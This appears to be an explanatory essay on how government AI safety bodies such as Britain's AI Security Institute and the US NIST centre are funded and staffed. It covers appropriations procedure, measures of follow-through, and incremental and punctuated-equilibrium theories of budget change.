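# Predicting whether government AI safety commitments get funded and staffed

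## How an announcement becomes money and staff

Since 2023 governments have announced public bodies to study and reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models for harmful abilities, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States placed a similar institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. That institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. The European Union set up an AI Office within the European Commission, its executive arm, and other countries have founded institutes or promised research programmes. Some of these bodies now have regular budgets and permanent staff, others have stayed small, and a few never hired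 anyone.

Government AI safety commitments differ in follow-through, meaning how fully an announced body receives the promised money and staff and keeps them over several budget cycles. The announcement alone is a poor guide to follow-through because the person making it rarely controls the later decisions.

### From speech to desk in the United States

The US government may announce a commitment in a speech, a press release or an executive order, which is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. None of these releases any money, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law that provides money for a stated purpose and period. An existing agency can still start work at once if it already has funds for a purpose broad enough to cover the new task. But a new body that relies on its parent agency's spare money has no claim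 to funding the following year.

Congress may then pass an authorisation, a law that creates a body or permits spending on it, usually up to a stated sum, but does not provide the money. What newspapers call "a $50 million bill" may therefore provide no funding. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that Congress may fund an authorised body at a lower level or not at all, even where the authorising law calls for "not less than" a certain amount. The body's legal duties still remain in force, so an agency can be required to do work it cannot pay for.

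Congress can also appropriate money without a current authorisation. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counted $461 billion in appropriations for 2022 under 422 expired authorisations. The requirement to authorise first is a House and Senate rule, and both chambers can waive it. Unless the House has done so, any member can object to an unauthorised body's funding in a spending bill, and if the objection is upheld, the funding is removed. Saturno notes that an executive order does not solve this problem unless it rests on a statute. A centre inside an older agency is safer, since the agency's general legal authority may be broad enough to cover it.

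The next step is the budget request, the sum the executive asks the legislature to provide. The president should send it by the first Monday in February, for a fiscal year (the budget year) that starts on 1 October. The agency starts work on its request about a year before the February deadline. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows NIST handling three budgets at once in March 2026: it was planning how to spend fiscal 2026, taking its fiscal 2027 request through White House review and starting on fiscal 2028. A new body announced that month would probably have been too late for the 2027 request. Unless Congress added the money unasked, the body would wait for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, a year and a half after the announcement. The department or the White House budget office can drop the item at any point during that time, and outsiders may never learn that it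 had been included.

The request then goes to the House and Senate Appropriations Committees. Each committee has 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts one annual spending bill under a ceiling for a whole group of agencies. NIST shares its bill with the FBI and NASA, so a new AI body competes with them for money. The committees can depart a long way from the president's request. For fiscal 2026 the request for NIST was $831.9 million; the Senate committee proposed $1.605 billion, and the final law provided $1.847 billion. The House committee's bill for the whole group came to $80.245 billion, 19% above the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Committees sometimes propose less than the request, too. If one chamber funds a body and the other leaves it out, a handful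 of negotiators decide at the end whether it gets money.

Congress seldom passes its regular appropriations bills on time. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022) reports four years since fiscal 1977 in which all of them became law before the fiscal year began, most recently fiscal 1997. Congress usually covers the gap with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps funding at roughly last year's level until a full appropriation passes. Most continuing resolutions also forbid agencies to start new programmes. An established body can keep operating under these terms, but a body announced since the last full appropriation has no previous funding to continue. Unless its supporters in Congress secure an exception, called an "anomaly", it gets no money of its own until the stopgap ends.

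Agencies can wait months for full-year funding. Fiscal 2026 opened with a 42-day funding gap, during which agencies without money had to halt most of their work (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A continuing resolution followed, and the president signed the law that funds NIST on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. Funding for fiscal 2027 is also late. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) reported on 30 November that Congress had not completed the 12 appropriations bills and that the current stopgap would run out on 11 December. Trapnell also reported that a senator on the Appropriations Committee was hearing talk only of another stopgap, lasting into February or March.

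Even a full appropriation may not mention the body. In *Public Law 119–74* (2026), the fiscal 2026 act, the U.S. Congress gave NIST's research account a single sum of $1,249,239,000. The act also names two of NIST's manufacturing programmes and sets their amounts at $175 million and $37 million. The AI centre appears only in the accompanying explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, which provides "up to" $10 million for it.

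This is report language, meaning instructions in the text that accompanies an appropriations law. According to Aherne (2023), in *Appropriations Report Language*, it lacks the force of statute because the two chambers do not pass it as legislation and the president does not sign it, but agencies generally follow it because the same committees will decide next year's budget. "Up to $10 million" is a ceiling, so an agency that spent $4 million would be within it. For NIST's AI research as a whole, the negotiators wrote "no less than" $55 million, which is a floor. Congress can also turn such figures into law by referring to them in the act, as it did in the same act for the tables of the national weather and ocean agency.

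After the appropriations law is enacted, the agency writes a spending plan that divides up its lump sum. The Senate Appropriations Committee statement gave agencies 45 days, until 9 March 2026, to submit their plans, and required them to seek the committees' approval before cutting any activity named in the statement. A timeline that Gates and Szakal presented on 27 March listed NIST's plan as "under Executive Branch review", which suggests it was late. A commitment can fail at this stage without attracting notice, because the agency's leaders may protect other priorities or wait.

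The agency then has to write job descriptions, and hiring rules and pay scales become the obstacle. An agency that settles its plan in March has about six months left in the fiscal year to recruit. NIST can keep research money it hasn't spent by the end of September, because Congress made that account available until spent, but many other accounts expire.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain the hardest bargaining happens inside the government. The Treasury sets each department's totals in a spending review that covers several years. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and most investment budgets for a year longer. Parliament then votes on totals for whole departments, in a Main Estimate early in each financial year and a Supplementary Estimate near its end. It almost never refuses, because the governing party normally has a majority. The accounts later show the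 outturn, meaning what the department actually spent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's memorandum for 2025–26 (DSIT (2026)) lists £69.0 million for the AI Security Institute, but in a table that it describes as context and not "a firm spending commitment". A British institute is therefore most at risk when the Treasury sets the department's total and when the department divides it up.

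The European Union sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time in its multiannual financial framework; the current one ends in 2027. Within those ceilings, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agree on a budget each year. The budget includes an establishment plan, which lists the permanent and temporary posts each institution may fill. Money and posts need separate approval. A new office may have money for contracts but too few posts, in which case it borrows officials from other departments or hires contract staff, who fall outside the plan. An office that nobody foresaw when the framework began must also fit under ceilings that made no allowance for it, which usually means taking money from something else.

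### New money, moved money and money counted twice

A figure beside a body's name can be new money, money moved from another programme, or money already counted in another total. In the British table, DSIT reports the AI Security Institute's £69.0 million as a rise of £69.0 million on the year before, explaining that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". But the institute had been working since November 2023. The zero for the earlier year presumably reflects a change in where the department books the spending, so the reported rise does not measure growth in the institute's funding.

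Transfers can create the opposite false impression. In the same table, the research budget of the Office for Life Sciences drops from £129.0 million to £22.3 million within the year. Part of the money went to the health department and the Scottish and Welsh governments, and the rest went to the national research funder, which now runs the programmes. Adding the office's April figure to the funder's February figure would count some of the money twice. A similar mistake is possible with the American statement, because the $55 million for NIST's AI research already includes the AI centre's $10 million.

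Headline totals can mislead too. NIST's budget rose by 60% in fiscal 2026, from $1,157 million to $1,847 million, but nearly all of the increase was for outside projects that members of Congress had picked, and the agency's own research money fell by $13 million. Gates and Szakal say that NIST would protect emerging technology, among other priorities, and spread the loss over its remaining work, so a protected AI programme in such a year is partly funded by cuts to other programmes. Comparisons over time can become impossible when an agency changes its budget categories. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the fiscal 2027 request replaces the three programmes in NIST's research account with seven new ones.

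### Measuring follow-through

Three measures define follow-through precisely enough that two people could check it and agree. The money ratio is the money provided divided by the money announced, over the same years. The staff ratio is the number of posts filled divided by the number planned, in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time employees count as one. The third measure, survival, is yes or no. A body survives if it has received money in three successive yearly budgets and a government other than the one that announced it has kept it going. A renamed body still counts as the same one if its staff and task continue. If no new government has yet written a budget, the answer is "open".

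The money ratio has a precedent in PEFA, an international programme for assessing public finances. PEFA's *PI-1. Aggregate expenditure outturn* divides a government's actual spending by its approved budget. The top score requires a result between 95% and 105%, judged over three years with allowance for one odd year. PEFA requires the original budget, not a later revision, and that rule is worth keeping for single bodies. The money ratio has to use the announced amount as its denominator, however, because a government that promises 100, budgets 60 and spends 60 has met its budget but spent less than it promised. In March 2025 the British government announced £42 million for a programme to test AI in public services, and DSIT's Supplementary Estimate for that year contains £40.5 million for it, a good ratio of 0.96.

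Governments nearly always announce funding in cash terms, so comparing a promise with later payments requires a rule for inflation. The strict rule is to convert the payments to prices in the year of the announcement. A government that pays every promised dollar will then score slightly below 1, which seems fair, since the money buys less than the audience had reason to expect.

In a hypothetical example, the US government announces an institute with $100 million over three years and 100 posts. The government is operating under a continuing resolution in the first year, so the host department lends the institute $10 million from an older programme. Congress then appropriates money for the institute itself, while prices rise by about 4% a year.

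| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received | $10m | $26m | $27m | $63m |
| Price level (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 104 | 108 | |
| In year 1 prices | $10m | $25m | $25m | $60m |
| Of which moved from another programme | $10m | 0 | 0 | $10m |
| Posts filled at year's end | 10 | 35 | 50 | |

The money ratio, adjusted for inflation, is 60 divided by 100, or 0.60. Without the adjustment it would be 0.63, and funding would appear to rise in the third year. To measure how much the government added to its total effort, we exclude the borrowed $10 million, which lowers the ratio to 0.50. The staff ratio is also 0.50. We calculate it from the original plan because the department could otherwise quietly cut the plan to 80 posts and report that it had filled 63% of them. The institute has passed three budgets under one government, so we don't yet know whether it would survive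 a change of government.

### Four forecasts for the same institute

Suppose an election now brings in a new government that promises to double the institute's budget to $54 million next year. The institute has no authorisation of its own, and few outside groups lobby for it.

On the incremental view, a year's budget is last year's with a small change, so the institute will get about $28 million whatever the speech promised. On the punctuated view, budgets change little for long periods, then change sharply when a surge of attention overcomes the rules and habits that kept them stable. The most likely result is then near $27 million, with a small but real chance of $54 million or more, or of almost nothing. On the political view, funding depends on organised supporters and legal design. The institute has neither, so people who hold this view would expect the new government to cut it or fold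 it into another office. On the symbolic view, the announcement has already brought the government most of the credit it wanted, so the forecast is a new name, a launch event, a flat budget and half of the promised posts still empty.

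## The incremental view that this year's budget predicts next year's

If an agency already has a budget, the simplest forecast for next year is this year's amount plus a few per cent. On the incremental view, this is also the best forecast in most years, because officials don't have the time or knowledge to decide every budget from scratch.

### Why officials start from last year

The general argument comes from *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), in which the political scientist Charles Lindblom imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. A fully rational administrator would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profit and the protection of small savings. The administrator would then list every possible policy, from strict central control to the abolition of all controls, and work out which served those values best. Lindblom thought this feasible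 only for very simple problems. Real administrators choose one main goal, such as steady prices, ignore most others and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one.

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, applied the argument to budgets in a 1964 book and summarised it in the encyclopedia article *Budgeting* (Smithies and Wildavsky). No agreed method exists for comparing the value of programmes that serve different people. An official who reviews the American bill that covers NIST, for example, would have to weigh tests of AI models against FBI agents and space probes. Officials therefore use shortcuts, such as judging the person who runs a programme when they can't judge the programme itself. When they need savings, they may cut everything by the same percentage and see who protests.

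The most important shortcut is to accept last year's budget and look only at the proposed changes. A British Treasury official warned against this habit in 1911. Wildavsky called the accepted part the base, the spending level at which everyone involved expects a programme to continue, and the yearly change to it the increment. Agencies also expect a "fair share" of any general rise or cut. In Philadelphia, every department got something from the city's investment budget because officials saw the projects partly as a way to keep the departments going.

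Stable roles make the calculation easier still. In Wildavsky's account of Washington, agencies press for more money and the White House budget office trims their requests to fit the president's programme. The House Appropriations Committee makes cuts to protect the Treasury, and its Senate counterpart hears appeals against them. Each participant relies on the others to behave as usual, so if an agency asked for less than it wanted, reviewers would wrongly assume it didn't need more.

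An agency therefore asks for somewhat more than it expects to get. If it asks for far too much, the reviewers stop trusting its figures and may give it less than they would have if it had made a moderate request. House committee members cut requests to protect the Treasury, but they usually still give an agency more than it got the previous year, which satisfies their constituents.

### The rules as equations

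Otto Davis, M. A. H. Dempster and Wildavsky turned this account into equations in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). They wrote y(t) for an agency's appropriation in year t and x(t) for the request that reached Congress, after the White House budget office had reviewed it. They proposed three rules for the request:

- x(t) = b·y(t−1) + noise. The agency asks for a fixed percentage of last year's appropriation. The noise is a random amount, averaging zero, that stands for everything the rule leaves out.
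- x(t) = b₁·y(t−1) + b₂·[y(t−1) − x(t−1)] + noise. The agency also reacts to last year's cut. If it asked for $11 million and received $10 million, the bracket equals −$1 million. With b₁ at 1.10 and b₂ at −0.5, it now asks for $11.5 million instead of $11 million, to make up for the cut. With a positive b₂ it would take the hint and ask for less.
- x(t) = b₃·x(t−1) + noise. The agency builds on its own last request, whatever Congress did with it.

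Three corresponding rules describe how Congress responds to requests. In the simplest, y(t) = a·x(t) + noise, Congress grants a fixed percentage of the request. The second is the same, except that part of any departure from that percentage last year carries over into this year. In the third, Congress responds separately to the part of a request that breaks the agency's usual pattern, as it might if it suspected padding.

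Combining the simplest rule from each set, without the noise, gives y(t) = a·b·y(t−1), so funding grows or shrinks at a constant rate. If an agency asks for 110% of its base each year and Congress grants 97% of the request, its funding grows by 6.7% a year, since 1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067. An agency that starts with $10 million has about $13.8 million after five years and reaches $28 million after about 16. If prices rise by 3% a year, the $13.8 million buys only what $11.9 million bought at the start. To double its budget in one year at the same approval rate, the agency would have to ask for 206% of its base, and a request that large would damage its credibility.

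The noise turns this figure into a range. If the noise typically moves each year's budget about 10% up or down, independently of other years, the budget after five years has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between $11 million and $17 million. Real budget changes may not be this mild, and John Padgett's later proof about the distribution of budget changes made that easier to test.

### What the good fit shows

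Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky fitted the rules separately to more than half of the US government's non-defence agencies for 1947 to 1963. The simplest rule in each set usually fitted best. Cowles (1979), in *Continuity and Change in Municipal Budgetary Choice*, reports that the great majority of the correlations in this and similar studies exceeded 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

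The percentages did not always hold for the whole period, and the breaks were concentrated in the first budgets of President Eisenhower's administration, which replaced President Truman's in 1953. According to Cowles, the economist O. E. Williamson used the same results to argue that a new president often significantly changes the growth rates of major agencies. A forecaster can therefore rely on the rules more within an administration than across an election.

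The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Wanat, in *Bases of Budgetary Incrementalism* (1974), used sensitivity tests to show that they do not justify conclusions about strategy. In a made-up case, an agency's request rises in equal steps from $10 million to $28 million over ten years, and Congress grants it in full in odd years and cuts it by a fifth in even years. The appropriation falls by 4% in the second year, then rises by 46%, falls by 9% and rises by 41%. Such swings would make planning very hard, yet the correlation between request and appropriation is still 0.93, because both rise over the decade and that shared trend outweighs the yearly changes.

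Correlations across agencies mislead for a similar reason, as Cowles shows with five invented agencies whose budgets range from $10 to $50. Two grow by 40% in a year and one shrinks by 20%, but the correlation between the two years' budgets is still 0.94 because the agencies' order by size hardly changes.

A second objection is that the budget may stay close to last year's simply because earlier laws and commitments fix most of it. Wanat found a better explanation by separating an agency's mandatory requests from the rest. *Incrementalism in Appropriations*, by Anderson and Harbridge, summarises a related point from John Gist's articles of 1974 and 1977, that no one can follow an incremental strategy when the amount is outside their control.

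Defenders of the incremental view can answer that a forecast needs a regular pattern, not the motive behind it. That is a fair reply for an old agency with thousands of permanent staff, whose salaries will hold its budget up next year whatever the motive. It works less well for a young AI institute with few unavoidable costs, because it has only a few dozen people, many of them on loan or on short contracts. Malachowski, Bookheimer and Lowery (1987), in *The Theory of the Budgetary Process*, raise a further doubt about motives. They call the traditional theory unusually successful but note that the roles on which Wildavsky based it had since changed considerably.

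Anderson and Harbridge ran a fairer test, because they left out mandatory spending such as Social Security. They studied domestic spending that Congress decides each year, from 1955 to 2002, and adjusted it for inflation. Their data cover whole agencies and also subaccounts, the smallest items they could follow, such as help to the states for planting trees. They counted rises and falls alike:

| Change from the year before | Agencies | Subaccounts |
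|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| 10.1% to 30% | 24.9% | 21.8% |
| 30.1% to 50% | 8.7% | 7.4% |
| 50.1% to 100% | 7.3% | 13.8% |
| Doubled or cut to zero | 5.5% | 9.8% |

Anderson and Harbridge conclude that "incremental" is a poor description of the federal budget. Their conclusion depends on the cutoff for a small change, which researchers have set anywhere from 2% to 30%. Wildavsky used 30%, according to Cowles, and by that standard 78% of the agency changes were incremental. The frequencies in the table are more useful to a forecaster than either label. An agency's funding stayed within 10% of the previous year's about half the time, while a subaccount's funding changed by more than half almost one year in four. The subaccounts were even less steady in 1955–79, the part of the data closest to the original study, when only 39% of the changes were within 10%.

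### Stable agencies with unstable programmes

Agency totals can be steady because the programmes inside them move in opposite directions. *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process* (Natchez and Bupp, 1973) followed 23 programmes of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US government's nuclear work, over fifteen years. Bupp had worked on the commission's staff and could use its internal financial records, which show the contest for money before any request reached Congress. The commission's total budget grew only marginally, but five of the programmes were cancelled and funding for most of the others fluctuated widely.

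Natchez and Bupp concluded that the regularities in the 1966 study reflect the stability of the government's administrative structure. Inside that structure, they saw "policy entrepreneurs", energetic division directors who built support for their programmes among officials, members of Congress and outside groups. They insisted that programmes have to compete for money even to continue. If they are right, a programme's base needs defending every year, and a change of director can put it at risk.

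One reply is that Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky had allowed for "deviant cases" that their rules did not cover, and suggested that work on single programmes could build on their results. Another is that Natchez and Bupp left congressional action out of their figures, so their evidence is about how the commission and the White House drew up programme budgets, and shows little about how Congress treated them.

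Their "prosperity score" is also flawed. It divides a programme's share of the agency's budget in a given year by its average share over the whole period, then multiplies by 100. Cowles points out that a score of 88 could mean either a cut or slower growth than the agency's. For instance, a programme may average 10% of the budget. If the agency grows from $100 million to $125 million and the programme from $10 million to $11 million, the programme's share drops to 8.8% and its score to 88, although it has 10% more money. The score can therefore exaggerate how badly programmes fared, but this does not account for the five cancellations.

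Later research supports the main objection. Olson (1987), in *The Incremental Budgetary Theory Revisited*, tested the theory under favourable conditions, using 47 agencies that had earlier provided the strongest case for it and two four-year periods when budget relationships should have been stable. The incremental rules still could not adequately describe how the appropriations subcommittees decided on programmes and projects. Cowles compared budget records with interviews in two Massachusetts cities and found a milder departure from the theory. Most decisions were incremental, but non-incremental ones were much more frequent than researchers often presume and generally had causes outside the decision-makers' control.

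This matters for AI bodies because most sit inside larger organisations. The US centre's budget, for instance, is a very small part of NIST's research account. A forecaster could predict the account to within 2% and still be badly wrong about the centre, since NIST's leaders could double or halve its budget with little visible effect on the total. The subaccount column in the table is a better guide to such bodies, though even subaccounts are often larger than an AI institute's budget.

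### A new body has no base

The equations don't work for a newly announced body. Its previous appropriation is zero, and any percentage of zero is zero, so the simplest rule predicts that it will never request or receive money. The rule based on last year's request does slightly better. It predicts that a body that asked for $10 million and received nothing would ask for about the same again, but it can't predict the first request. The 1966 data can't help with new bodies, because fitting the rules requires a long run of budgets, and any agency with one has already survived its early years.

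Wildavsky recognised that agencies win large additions to the base by proposing new programmes to meet crises, or through campaigns with plenty of advertising and salesmanship. He also described how British hospital boards, when they could not tell what something ought to cost, looked at what comparable hospitals spent. Officials who set the first budget of an AI institute may likewise copy a foreign institute's figure, or settle for whatever the host department can spare. That figure may have little to do with the cost of testing AI models, but later budgets will start from it.

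Timing also makes it harder to fund a new body. *Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process* (Dempster and Wildavsky, 1980) describes how the White House budget office set a target for each agency in the spring and tried to hold back 2% or 3% of the total for contingencies, mostly pay rises. Agencies tended to treat their targets as guaranteed minimums. Once the office had sent out the targets, more money for one programme meant less for another. A new body announced in the summer would therefore have had to take money from agencies that already regarded it as theirs.

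Under the growth rule, an early gain is worth much more than a later one. If a body's supporters win an extra $1 million in its first budget, and the money becomes part of a base that grows by 6.7% a year, the body gains $13.6 million over ten years. The same $1 million won in the sixth budget brings $5.7 million by the end of the tenth, and a one-off grant that never enters the base brings $1 million. Supporters who accept a small pilot budget in the hope of expanding it later may therefore be making an expensive mistake. A body that starts at $10 million needs 16 years to reach the level at which a more ambitious one could have started.

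An early budget increase may also outlast later cuts. Dempster and Wildavsky found that federal spending fell in lean periods by much less than it had risen before, so each cycle began from a higher base. But their evidence comes from decades of rapid growth. Federal spending rose from about 20% of national output in 1961 to nearly 25% in 1979, mainly through social programmes. A small research body in a shrinking account can't count on the same protection.

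One year's money does not automatically create a base, because a base consists of shared expectations. Money borrowed from a host agency creates no such expectations in Congress. The "up to $10 million" for the US centre creates only slightly firmer ones, because NIST may spend less and that smaller sum may become the norm. A new body also has no record with the appropriations subcommittee, whose members must take much of what agencies tell them on trust.

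The second and third budgets are therefore more informative than the first. If the agency repeats its request and the committee argues only about the size of the increase, the body probably has a base, and the growth rule becomes a reasonable forecast. If the committee is still asking why the body exists, this year's figure is a poor guide to next year's.

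## The punctuated view that long stability is broken by rare large jumps

The growth rule can't account for a budget that doubles or vanishes in a single year. Yet Anderson and Harbridge found that almost one in ten yearly changes to subaccounts was of this kind. In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a theory to explain both the years of stability and the sudden large changes. They called it punctuated equilibrium, after the idea in palaeontology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. In budgeting, a punctuation is a rare change far larger than the usual increment. According to the theory, the obstacles that keep budgets stable also make the eventual jumps larger.

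### How pressure becomes a jump

The theory starts from scarce attention. A president or parliament can deal with only a few issues at a time, and governments receive far more warnings and requests than that. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) restates that leaders therefore cannot respond to problems in proportion to their importance, so they pick a few and leave the rest to lower-level officials.

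Those officials usually belong to a settled group of insiders that also includes the legislators on the relevant committee and the organisations the policy affects. The insiders share a way of describing the issue, which Baumgartner and Jones called its "policy image". Staff at a standards agency, for example, may regard AI testing as a technical matter for a few dozen scientists. As long as nobody outside the group takes an interest, next year's budget will be close to this year's, and the punctuated and incremental views lead to the same forecast.

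The insiders may see a problem growing but lack the authority to respond on the scale it needs, so they have to win over other people, each of whom can delay or refuse. Institutional friction means the rules and the effort of reaching a decision, which together hold policy still until the pressure is great enough to move it a long way. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues compare the process to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates in place while strain builds up, and when they finally slip, the violence comes from the stored strain, not from a sudden extra push. On this account, a government that has neglected a problem for ten years will make a bigger change when it acts than one that adjusted a little every year.

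*Policy Macropunctuations* (Jones, Baumgartner and True, 2002) attributes large jumps to new ways of thinking about a problem, newly mobilised groups and changes in institutions, which can reinforce one another. For instance, if politicians begin to see AI testing as a matter of national security, defence committees may hold hearings, and press coverage of those hearings may draw in more politicians. Leaders who act at this point tend to overshoot because they are making up for years of delay. They may also create a new agency, whose staff and commitments then help to sustain funding after the problem has eased.

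The pressure needed for a jump depends on what else is on the agenda. Baumgartner and Breunig's group point out that a serious problem may have to wait during a war or an economic crisis, while a lesser one gets through easily because it resembles the government's current priority, as many issues related to terrorism did in the United States. So there is no level of AI risk at which funding automatically rises.

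### Why steady adjustment would produce a bell curve

If governments adjusted every budget in proportion to need, small and moderate changes would be common and very large ones almost unknown. Prices, workloads, wages and hundreds of other things push a government's spending needs up or down each year, and most of these effects cancel out. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many influences tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve, if the influences are independent and none dominates, whatever the distribution of each one.

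Padgett showed in 1980 that the rules of Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky also imply a bell curve of yearly budget changes. Researchers could now test the incremental view by checking the shape of that distribution, which avoids the correlations that shared growth had inflated. Padgett also proposed a different model, in which an official looking for savings tries a small cut, checks whether it is enough, and if not tries a slightly larger one. If the official has a one-in-four chance of stopping at each step, a quarter of the searches end at the first step, but about 6% go on for more than ten. Most of the resulting changes are tiny and a few are very large, even though each step is small.

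Compared with a bell curve, a graph of such changes has a taller, narrower peak, fewer moderate changes on either side, and fat tails, meaning a larger number of extreme changes at the ends. Kurtosis measures this shape. It is the average of the fourth powers of the changes' distances from the average change, divided by the square of the variance (the average squared distance). Every bell curve scores 3, however wide it is, and fat-tailed curves score more. Because of the fourth power, a change ten times as far from the average counts ten thousand times as much, so one typing error in the data can dominate the result.

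Researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis. For every possible set of four changes, they take the gap between the largest and the smallest and subtract three times the gap between the middle two. They then average the results and divide by twice the average gap between two changes drawn at random. A bell curve has an L-kurtosis of about 0.123, and the maximum is 1.

Many budget researchers claim that the tail of the distribution of budget changes follows a power function, in which the probability of a change larger than x equals k·x^(−β), where k and β are constants. Each doubling of x divides the probability by 2^β. With β at 1.5, changes above 50% are about 2.8 times rarer than changes above 25%, and changes above 100% are about 2.8 times rarer again. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes (a log-log plot), a power function is a straight line with slope −β, and a flatter line means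 extreme changes are more common. A bell curve on the same graph bends sharply downwards.

### What the budget records show

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) was the largest test. It used national budgets from the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, as well as American state budgets and Danish local ones. It pooled the yearly changes within each data set and found that they followed a power function in every one, under both presidential and parliamentary systems. The exponents differed, with local budgets less punctuated than national ones, and differences between countries corresponded to differences in their formal institutions.

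In most of the systems, increases were also more punctuated than cuts. This is partly because a budget can't fall by more than 100% but can rise by any amount. Jones and colleagues (2009) also refer to a "contagion of urgency" when governments expand a programme, whereas a cut involves more bargaining and concessions to the losers. Long-term contracts and permanent staff slow cuts too, though a young AI institute has few of either.

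If friction is the cause, jumps should be more extreme in decisions that need more people's agreement. Baumgartner and colleagues tested this with 32 sets of records from three countries, covering everything from elections and news stories to budgets. They calculated how much each topic's share of attention or money changed from one period to the next. All but one of the sets had an L-kurtosis clearly above the bell curve's 0.123; the exception, a figure of 0.025 for Danish radio news, looks like a misprint for 0.25. A selection of the scores:

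| | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| National elections | 0.22–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Laws (in Denmark, bills and government reports) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Budgets | 0.48–0.54 | 0.43–0.49 | 0.64 |

Budgets are far more punctuated than anything else in all three countries, which supports the theory. The evidence that punctuation rises steadily through the stages leading up to budgets is weaker. American laws score the same as presidential elections and lower than House hearings (0.33), although a law needs much wider agreement than a hearing. *New York Times* stories score 0.28, although editors face few formal obstacles to changing the subject. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that friction is only part of the explanation and suggest that imitation, as in a market bubble, can also produce sudden swings.

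Pooling budget lines that differ in volatility can also create fat tails. In a made-up case, 90 budget lines have yearly changes with a standard deviation of 5% and ten have a standard deviation of 30%. (About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the average.) Every line follows its own bell curve and no pressure builds up, yet the kurtosis of the pooled changes is about 19. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the published curves whether each body faces a small risk of a jump or a few volatile bodies account for most of the jumps.

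The evidence on which countries have the most friction is mixed. Jones (2017) compared 24 countries and found more punctuated budgets in federal systems, but only weak support for the other institutional causes. *The shape of the budget. European countries' public expenditure through crises* (Cavalieri, 2025) found the punctuated pattern in all 30 European countries it covered, using spending from 1995 to 2022. France had the mildest case, with an L-kurtosis of 0.211 for broad spending categories, and Estonia the most extreme, at 0.828.

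Cavalieri then tested several possible causes among the group's EU members. The theory implies that a strong second chamber of parliament should produce either tiny changes or huge ones, but Cavalieri found that the largest changes were smaller where the second chamber was stronger. Each step up a three-step scale of second-chamber strength was associated with increases about 4.8 percentage points smaller at the top end of the distribution and cuts about 3.4 points smaller at the bottom. Large increases were also smaller under stricter EU budget rules. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont report that Shafi and Mallinson found policy responses to COVID-19 in 80 countries to be similarly punctuated whether or not the country was federal. A forecaster has good reason to expect jumps in government budgets, but little basis for raising or lowering the odds because of a country's constitution.

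### Is the tail really a power function?

A straight line on a log-log plot is weaker evidence of a power law than it looks, because other fat-tailed curves can also look straight, particularly when few observations lie in the tail. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) presents a stricter test and applies it to many famous cases, several of which fail.

Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, tested whether a power function could describe the American budget data that Breunig and Jones had used in 2011, with 204 yearly changes each for total, domestic and defence spending. Fatke first estimated where the tail began and which exponent fitted it best, then generated artificial data sets from the fitted function and calculated the share that matched it less well than the real data did. A share of 10% or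 less would have ruled out the power function. The shares were 25% for total spending, 62% for domestic and 42% for defence, so the test did not rule it out for any of the three.

Fatke then compared the power function with the exponential, log-normal and Weibull curves, and none of them fitted significantly better or worse. Only 48 to 69 of the 204 changes in each series lay in the tail, which left very few observations for telling the curves apart. The fitted exponents were 6.1 for total spending, 7.8 for domestic and 4.8 for defence, each with a standard error above 1. They are larger than they would be for plain percentages because Fatke measured changes on a scale that starts at 1. Fatke also defined them for the curve itself, which adds a further 1 compared with β. The lower exponent for defence would mean a fatter tail, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Separate tests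 of increases and cuts gave much the same result.

*Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (2023) shows that rounding and noise in the data can bias tests for power functions, and offers this as a reason why even earthquakes and wealth have done badly on them. This is of limited use in defending power functions here, because they did not fail the test on the budget data. The problem is that other curves passed too. Researchers also disagree about how to measure tails, and Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a recent debate over whether L-kurtosis, the traditional choice, is the best one.

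The broader claim that budget changes have fat tails doesn't depend on this dispute, because exponential and log-normal tails are also fatter than a bell curve's. But the choice of curve greatly affects the estimated odds of a very large jump.

### From $11 million to $28 million

Suppose a centre with a budget of $11 million hopes for $28 million next year, a rise of 155%. The following numbers are illustrative. One forecaster believes yearly changes follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 15%. Another believes a tenth of yearly changes are rises of more than 25%, and that rises above that point follow a power function with an exponent of 1.5.

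| Rise of more than | Bell curve | Power function |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | once in 11 years | once in 10 years |
| 50% | once in 740 years | once in 28 years |
| 100% | once in 8 billion years | once in 80 years |
| 155% | practically never | once in about 150 years |

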